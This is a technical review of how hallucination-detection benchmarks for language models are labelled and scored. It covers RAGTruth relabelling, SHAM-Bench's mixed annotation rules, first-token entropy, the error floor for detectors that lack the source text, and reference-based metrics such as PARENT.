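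Some of the additions are plainly errors. One source reports that an illness affected 100 people, 95 passengers and 5 crew, but the summary has "100 passengers and 5 crew". Others are errors only on a strict reading, as when the source calls a country the easiest place from which to enter Syria and the response calls it a common route.

LettuceDetect's precision on whole responses rose from 80 per cent with the original labels to 91 per cent with the new ones, so many of its apparent false alarms were probably real errors. Its recall fell from 78 to 55 per cent. LettuceDetect was trained on RAGTruth's original annotations, so it may have learned to miss the errors those annotators missed. Some of GPT-5-mini's apparent false alarms on RAGTruth may also be real errors.

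Yu and colleagues' review also has weaknesses. The reviewers were developing a detector, and they looked only at responses that a model had flagged, though a check of 70 others suggested that few needed changes. In an earlier project, annotators relabeled 408 of the test responses, and the number of marked spans rose from 86 to 865. Carelessness alone can't easily explain a tenfold increase, so the new annotators probably applied a stricter standard.

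Neither human nor model labels are a reliable standard on their own. In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026), trained annotators judging sentences were right about 77 per cent of the time individually, and 89 per cent when two agreed. In *LEMON* (2026), Qwen2.5-32B labelled new responses to RAGTruth's inputs, and a sample check found that it mainly erred by marking too much. A better test of SHAM-Bench's labels would have several people judge a random sample of marked and unmarked text without seeing the annotators' or detectors' decisions.

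### Mixed rules and the weight of RAGTruth

The datasets share a file format but define errors differently. Mu-SHROOM's annotators marked as few characters as possible, while those who labeled the BBC summaries often marked long stretches of text. HalluEntity labels units that average 1.6 words. RAGTruth counts added information as a hallucination even when it is true, while FaithBench puts true additions in a separate benign category.

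Huang and Lane reduced FaithBench's labels to hallucinated or not, but did not specify which label benign and questionable spans received. The choice affects the scores because 23 per cent of summaries in Bao and colleagues' data have no label of any kind, while 44 per cent have no unwanted hallucination. A detector that marks nothing would therefore score roughly 0.23 if both kinds of span count as hallucinated and 0.44 if neither does. GPT-5-mini's score of 0.39 falls between the two.

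Huang and Lane seem optimistic in expecting such differences not to affect the ranking of detectors. GPT-5-mini is prompted to give the shortest possible spans, which suits Mu-SHROOM better than the BBC summaries, and a detector trained on one dataset also learns that dataset's typical span length.

RAGTruth supplies all the texts for two of the six tasks and a quarter of the summaries. These make up 41 per cent of the benchmark's texts and determine about 37 per cent of the overall score. Huang and Lane acknowledge that this favours detectors trained on RAGTruth. There are few alternatives, and *CORTEX* (2026) calls RAGTruth the only public RAG benchmark with human span labels fine enough for token-level evaluation.

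Relying on one dataset is risky because a detector can exploit patterns unrelated to faithfulness. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) warns that features of RAGTruth's tasks may correlate with its labels. For example, a program that flagged every business description and nothing else, without reading any responses, would have a response-level F1 of 2 × 579 / (900 + 943) = 0.63 across the three tasks. Niu and colleagues reported the same score for GPT-4 Turbo.

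Scoring each task separately, as SHAM-Bench does, removes this shortcut but leaves others. *Evidence Graph Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports that in RAGTruth's question answering, the share of responses with an error ranges from 4.4 per cent for GPT-4 to 51.2 per cent for the smallest Llama 2. A detector could therefore use a model's writing style to predict the label.

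### The first token of a hallucinated span

Token-level F1 gives every token in a span the same weight, but the first may be much easier to detect than the rest. Snel and Oh (2025), in *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones*, studied this with RAGTruth's responses from Mistral 7B and the three Llama 2 models. They recomputed the probabilities that each model had assigned to possible next tokens, and from these the entropy at each position:

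entropy = −Σ p(v) × log p(v)

The sum covers every token *v* that the model could have written next, and is larger when the probability is spread more widely. Snel and Oh then measured how well entropy separates hallucinated tokens from correct ones, according to their position in the span. In all four models, the AUROC was close to 0.8 for the first token and only slightly above 0.5 for later ones.

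This is likely because the first token constrains the ones that follow. When the model makes up a time for the restaurant's happy hour, it could start with almost any number. Once it has written "4", the "pm to" that follows is easy to predict, even though it is part of the same hallucination.

The median span was six to eight tokens long, so most hallucinated tokens come after the first token in their span and are harder to detect. If every span had seven tokens, with an AUROC of 0.80 for the first and 0.52 for each of the others, the AUROC over all hallucinated tokens would be (0.80 + 6 × 0.52) / 7 = 0.56. A researcher who saw only that figure might dismiss a signal that is quite good at finding where errors begin.

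F1 has the same effect. A detector that marks only the first token of a seven-token span, with no false alarms, has a precision of 1 and a recall of 1/7, for an F1 of 0.25. That detector could still be useful during generation, when a system needs to stop before it produces more hallucinated text. To mark finished text, it would need a second step to find where the span ends. Reporting how many spans a detector catches at the first token, alongside F1, would distinguish early detection from the ability to mark whole spans.

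One reason for caution is that the AUROC for the first token varied greatly from one response to another. Snel and Oh also compared hallucinated tokens with correct tokens in general, rather than with the first tokens of correct names, dates and phrases. Those first tokens may have high entropy too, since a model often has several good ways to begin a phrase, and an entropy-based detector would then flag many of them. The result also depends on annotators starting each span exactly where the error begins.

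## What cannot be judged without the aligned source

Huang and Lane gave every detector in SHAM-Bench a source or retrieved evidence. On some other benchmarks, detectors get less information than the annotators had.

| Benchmark | What the annotators saw | What the detector sees | What "supported" means | Who wrote the errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaDes | Original and altered passages | Altered passage | Same meaning as the original wording | BERT |
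| Mu-SHROOM | Question, answer and Wikipedia | Question, answer and the chatbot's logits | Backed by Wikipedia | Chatbots |
| SimpleText, without source | Source abstract and output (a program set the labels) | Output | At least 90 per cent of tokens match the abstract | Simplification systems |
| TokenHD | Problem and solution (models set the labels) | Problem and solution | Correct in fact and logic | GPT-4o-mini |
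| RAGTruth | Source and response | Source and response | Backed by the source | Language models |
| Zhou and colleagues | Source and output, plus a reference for translations | Source and output | Backed by the source | Translation and summarisation systems |
| SwissGov-RSD | Both language versions | Both language versions | Matched in the other version | Government offices, by mistranslating a page or updating only one version |

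In HaDes, Mu-SHROOM and the SimpleText sentences without sources, the labels depend on a text that the detector never receives. A detector can fail because it reasons badly or because its input does not contain the answer, and a better model would help only with the first problem. The HaDes pilot with GPT-3 showed that people also have difficulty judging without the missing text.

### One output, two sources

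Faithfulness is a relation between an output and its source, so an output on its own is neither faithful nor unfaithful. "The meeting will take place on Tuesday in Lyon" is a correct translation if the French source has *mardi* (Tuesday) and a wrong one if it has *jeudi* (Thursday). A detector given only the English receives the same input in both cases, so it cannot tell them apart.

This limits how accurate such a detector can be. Let y be an output, and let P(faithful | y) be the share of its occurrences that are faithful to their sources. A detector that accepts y is wrong whenever y is unfaithful, and one that flags y is wrong whenever y is faithful. The best policy is to bet on the more common case, which gives

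lowest error on y = min[P(faithful | y), P(unfaithful | y)]

Averaging over all outputs, weighted by how often each occurs, gives the lowest error rate that any detector without the source can achieve:

lowest error = Σ P(y) × min[P(faithful | y), P(unfaithful | y)]

Suppose 1,000 identical translated notices say "Tuesday", and 700 of them come from sources that say Tuesday. Accepting them all produces 300 errors, and flagging them all produces 700. A detector that sees only the English will therefore be wrong at least 30 per cent of the time on these notices, however large or well trained it is. Statisticians call this minimum the Bayes error. A detector that also sees the French can avoid these errors by checking whether the days match.

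Other outputs are easier to judge. In this invented example, a tenth of the translations are garbled:

| Output | Share of all outputs (%) | Unfaithful (%) | Best verdict | Errors per 100 outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "… on Tuesday in Lyon" | 50 | 30 | Accept | 15 |
| "… on Thursday in Lyon" | 40 | 5 | Accept | 2 |
| "… on the Tuesday of the hotel" | 10 | 95 | Flag | 0.5 |

The detector with the lowest error has an error rate of 17.5 per cent. 95 per cent of the outputs it flags are unfaithful, but it catches only 36 per cent of all unfaithful outputs (9.5 of every 26.5) and none of the wrong weekdays.

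Long outputs rarely occur twice, so for them P(faithful | y) has to mean the probability that the text is faithful given everything a reader could infer from it. Nobody can calculate this directly, but a detector's error rate gives an upper bound on the lowest possible error. RoBERTa had an error rate of 27.2 per cent on Liu and colleagues' HaDes test, so the lowest possible error there is probably no higher than about 27 per cent and could be far lower.

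A different test could measure what the source contributes. Gogoulou and colleagues paired each source with two outputs, so a model could learn something by comparing the outputs. A benchmark builder could instead pair each output with two sources, one that supports it and one that does not. A detector that ignored the source would be right exactly half the time, so any higher score would have to come from reading the source.

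### What an encyclopedia gets wrong

An encyclopedia can replace the source only when truth and faithfulness coincide. Either can occur without the other, which gives four combinations:

| French source | English output | Faithful? | True? | Verdict from an encyclopedia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Lyon est sur le Rhône* | Lyon is on the Rhône | Yes | Yes | Accept |
| *Lyon est la capitale de la France* | Lyon is the capital of France | Yes | No | Flag |
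| *Lyon est la capitale de la France* | Paris is the capital of France | No | Yes | Accept |
| *Lyon est sur le Rhône* | Lyon is on the Seine | No | No | Flag |

As a test of faithfulness, the encyclopedia fails on both translations of the false sentence. It rejects the correct translation, which preserves the mistake about the capital, and accepts the one that silently corrects it. Even a perfect fact-checker therefore has an error rate of

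P(faithful and false) + P(unfaithful and true)

How much this matters depends on the texts. In the study of BBC summaries, a perfect fact-checker would have missed only about a tenth of the best system's unfaithful summaries, because the rest were also false. It would be useless for checking the translation of a novel, because most statements in a faithful translation are not true of the real world.

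A word can also be wrong by both standards but need a different correction under each. If the system had translated the false sentence as "Marseille is the capital of France", "Marseille" would contradict both the source and an encyclopedia. An editor would change it to "Lyon" to match the source or "Paris" to match the encyclopedia.

Checking facts by comparing a statement with the source leads to the opposite mistakes: accepting the false statement about Lyon and flagging the true one about Paris. A court interpreter has to repeat a witness's false statement accurately, but someone who asks a chatbot for the capital of France wants the right answer even if a document in the prompt gives the wrong one.

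### Errors that show in the text

Lacking the source limits any detector's accuracy, but the effect may be small if most errors are visible in the output. Liu and colleagues hoped that detectors could use context to find contradictions and draw on common sense and world knowledge.

Liu and colleagues' examples show that clues from context vary in strength. One altered HaDes passage says the *New York Times* called a maker of tables and chairs one of 2019's "leading businessmen", where the original said "chair makers". Another calls Joseph Margulies a "documentary writer" just before naming his book on Guantánamo and the abuse of presidential power, where the original said "civil rights attorney". Liu and colleagues class these errors as unrelated to the central topic and in conflict with later context. But the context only makes the altered words less likely and doesn't rule them out, since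 a furniture maker can be a businessman and a documentary writer can write about Guantánamo.

Detectors can learn such clues, and the HaDes results show that the clues help. Anschütz, Gikalo and colleagues (2025), in *TUM-MiKaNi at SemEval-2025 Task 3*, trained a BERT-based model to recognise common patterns in hallucinations and combined it with a fact-checker that searched Wikipedia. The system finished in the top ten in eight of Mu-SHROOM's languages. That ranking does not show how much the patterns contributed, but adding retrieval suggests that the team did not expect the patterns to be enough.

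These clues are most useful for finding crude errors, such as the stray remarks and broken sentences in SimpleText. They cannot reveal that a fluent translation gives the wrong day, and they will probably become less useful as models write better.

### What the generating model's probabilities add

The probabilities a translation model assigns to its output words depend on the source, so they carry some information about it. A detector that uses these probabilities can do better than one that uses only the output text.

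Suppose the model was confident in 630 of the 700 correct "Tuesday" translations and in 120 of the 300 wrong ones. A detector that accepts the confident translations and flags the rest makes 120 + 70 = 190 errors, so the error rate falls from 30 to 19 per cent. Additional information cannot raise the lowest possible error rate, because a detector can ignore it, but it may not lower that rate either. Confidence would not help, for example, if the model had learned that *jeudi* means Tuesday, because it would then be just as confident in its wrong translations as in its correct ones.

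This is a good argument for using probabilities but a weak one for doing without the source. Calculating a translation model's probabilities requires the source, so anyone who can calculate them could also give the source to the detector. Probabilities are more useful when someone has stored them but lost or withheld the source.

A chatbot answering from memory has no source, so its probabilities reflect what it learned in training. *NCL-UoR at SemEval-2025 Task 3* (Hong, Markchom and colleagues, 2025) builds on SelfCheckGPT, which samples several answers from a model and checks them for inconsistencies. The researchers added external knowledge because the original method relied on what the model already knew, and they report an average IoU of 0.53 across languages.

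SHAM-Bench does not settle how useful signals from the generating model are, because Huang and Lane left out methods that need access to that model, including those that compare its answers or read its internal states. They invited the developers of these methods to submit results.

### When retrieved evidence can replace a source

Retrieval is the best substitute for a source when the question has a public answer. It improved the Mu-SHROOM detectors, and the SHAM-Bench scores suggest that it can work about as well as a real source. GPT-5-mini had an F1 of 0.64 on the Mu-SHROOM answers, 0.53 on the biographies and 0.26 on FAVABench when it used evidence retrieved by GPT-5. When it had the actual source, its F1 ranged from 0.39 on FaithBench's summaries to 0.60 on RAGTruth's answers. The comparison is rough because the datasets have different labels and different shares of hallucinated text.

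The Lyon notice is a harder case because the date of a local meeting may not appear anywhere else. If a search finds the original notice, the detector is then comparing the output with its source. If the search finds last year's notice for the same meeting, the detector may reject a correct translation.

The choice of evidence also changes what the detector measures. Checking a summary against other news reports shows whether it agrees with those reports, which may include facts that the summarised article left out. A summary that added one of those facts would pass the check, although its own source does not support it.

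### Questions that have no aligned source

Requiring a parallel corpus makes little sense when a person asks a chatbot an open question, because the answer has no source text and an evaluator has to judge whether it is true.

For some questions, the detector's input contains everything it needs. Min and colleagues give their TokenHD detectors a mathematical problem and a solution. A solution that says 7 × 8 = 54 is wrong whatever its writer had read. A perfect reasoner could label every step correctly without a source, so the lowest possible error is zero. The largest detector's F1 of 0.69 on problems from the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition, therefore reflects the detector's skill and the quality of the labels, not missing information.

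Factual questions are different because the answer depends on the world outside the text. Liu (2025) tried a new way of labelling such answers in the Chinese part of Mu-SHROOM. Annotators used Google or GPT-4o to help check facts and rewrote each answer until it was accurate, while software recorded their edits. This method identified more hallucinations than marking spans had, and the annotators agreed with one another more.

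If an answer has no aligned text, correcting it creates one, and the edits show which words were wrong. The corrected answer helps the annotator but not the detector, because it exists only after someone has checked the original. A higher count of hallucinations also does not prove that the labels are better, because people who rewrite a sentence may change words that were already correct. HaDes instead starts with correct text and adds errors.

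### References that say too much or too little

Access to a parallel corpus doesn't guarantee a sound judgement, because the aligned text may be flawed. *Handling Divergent Reference Texts when Evaluating Table-to-Text Generation* (Dhingra, Faruqui and colleagues, 2019) studies systems that write a sentence about a person from a box of facts. It reports that 62 per cent of the reference sentences in WikiBio, a dataset that pairs such boxes with sentences from Wikipedia, contained information missing from the box.

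In an example from Dhingra and colleagues, the box lists Michael Dahlquist's dates and places of birth and death (Seattle, Washington, and Skokie, Illinois) and his occupation, drummer. The reference adds that he played "in the Seattle band Silkworm", which no system could get from the box. They scored three possible outputs, all of which give his name and dates and say he "was a drummer".

| How the output continues | BLEU | ROUGE | PARENT |
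|---|---|---|---|
| "in the California band Grateful Dead" | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| No continuation | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| "from Seattle, Washington" | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.84 |

BLEU ranks the sentence with the invented band first because "in the" and "band" also occur in the reference. ROUGE ranks the accurate statement about Seattle last. Dhingra and colleagues' PARENT score ranks all three sentences correctly by using the fact box as well as the reference.

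To measure precision, PARENT gives each word or short phrase in the output a credit:

credit = 1 if the phrase is in the reference, otherwise w

Here w is the estimated probability that the fact box supports the phrase. In the simplest version, w is the share of the phrase's words that appear in the box. "Washington" gets full credit because it is in the box, while "Grateful" and "Dead" get none because they are in neither text.

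For recall, PARENT weights each phrase in the reference by the same w. "Silkworm" has a weight of zero, so a system loses nothing by leaving it out. A second recall score measures how much of the fact box the output covers, and PARENT combines the two:

recall = (recall of reference)^(1 − λ) × (recall of fact box)^λ

A larger λ gives the fact box more influence. On WikiBio, λ averaged about 0.6. The final score is the F1 of precision and recall.

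Dhingra and colleagues compared the scores with human judgements of 16 systems on 1,100 examples, and PARENT agreed with those judgements better than BLEU and ROUGE did. The judges were told to penalise any information that was not in the box, even if it was true or valuable. Under that rule, they preferred the best family of systems, with an average rating of 0.40, to the references, which averaged 0.20. An evaluator who treated the reference as the ideal answer would have penalised some of those systems' better sentences.

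PARENT is still a crude test of support. The text with the invented band scores only 0.08 lower than the accurate statement about Seattle. Dahlquist died in Skokie, but "a drummer from Skokie, Illinois" would probably score about as well as the accurate version because the box contains both words. Dhingra and colleagues also acknowledge that their simple matching does not recognise paraphrases.

Different ways of using references can lead to opposite conclusions. Marturi and Elwazzan had a model revise simplified texts to bring them closer to their sources. One system's BLEU score rose from 7.63 to 15.00, but another's SARI score fell from 42.98 to 33.41. They interpret the higher BLEU scores as a sign of greater faithfulness. But the revised texts also kept more of the original wording, which alone could increase their overlap with a reference that used the same words.

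### Misaligned pairs and multiple correct translations

A corpus may also pair a source sentence with the wrong human translation. When a system translates that sentence, the misalignment makes it less reliable to compare the output with the reference, but the output can still be checked against the source.

Even a few misaligned references can distort an evaluation when hallucinations are rare. Suppose 50 of 1,000 translations are unfaithful, and 3 per cent of the references belong to other sentences. A perfect comparison with the references would flag the 50 unfaithful translations and about 28 faithful ones, so more than a third of its flags would be wrong.

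Comparing a text with its source may be unreliable if someone paired the two after they were written, for example by searching for the document behind a summary. The same risk arises when people treat two separately edited texts, such as the government pages that Wastl and colleagues collected, as source and translation.

Even a perfectly aligned reference may reflect only one reading of an ambiguous source. *Le médecin a vu son fils* can mean "The doctor saw his son" or "The doctor saw her son", because the French possessive does not show the doctor's sex. When there are multiple references, Dhingra and colleagues score the output against each one and keep the highest score, but this helps only if one of the translators chose the same reading as the system.

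Even with the source, annotators can't decide whether "his" or "her" is a hallucination unless the annotation rules cover ambiguity. Zhou and colleagues told annotators to accept any reading that the source allowed, which makes both translations faithful. Gogoulou and colleagues require the output to follow from the source. Read strictly, their rule would make both words hallucinations, since the French sentence establishes neither. Zhou and colleagues' rule is more practical for translation because English normally requires a choice. The stricter rule is reasonable for a summary or paraphrase in the same language, where the writer could keep the ambiguity.

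### False sources

An aligned source can still be wrong, for example if the French notice misprints the day of the meeting. Checking the output against both the source and outside evidence can show where an error came from. If the organiser's calendar contradicts the translation but agrees with the French notice, the translation system made the mistake. If the calendar contradicts both, the mistake was already in the notice, and the translator should keep the wrong day and tell the organiser.
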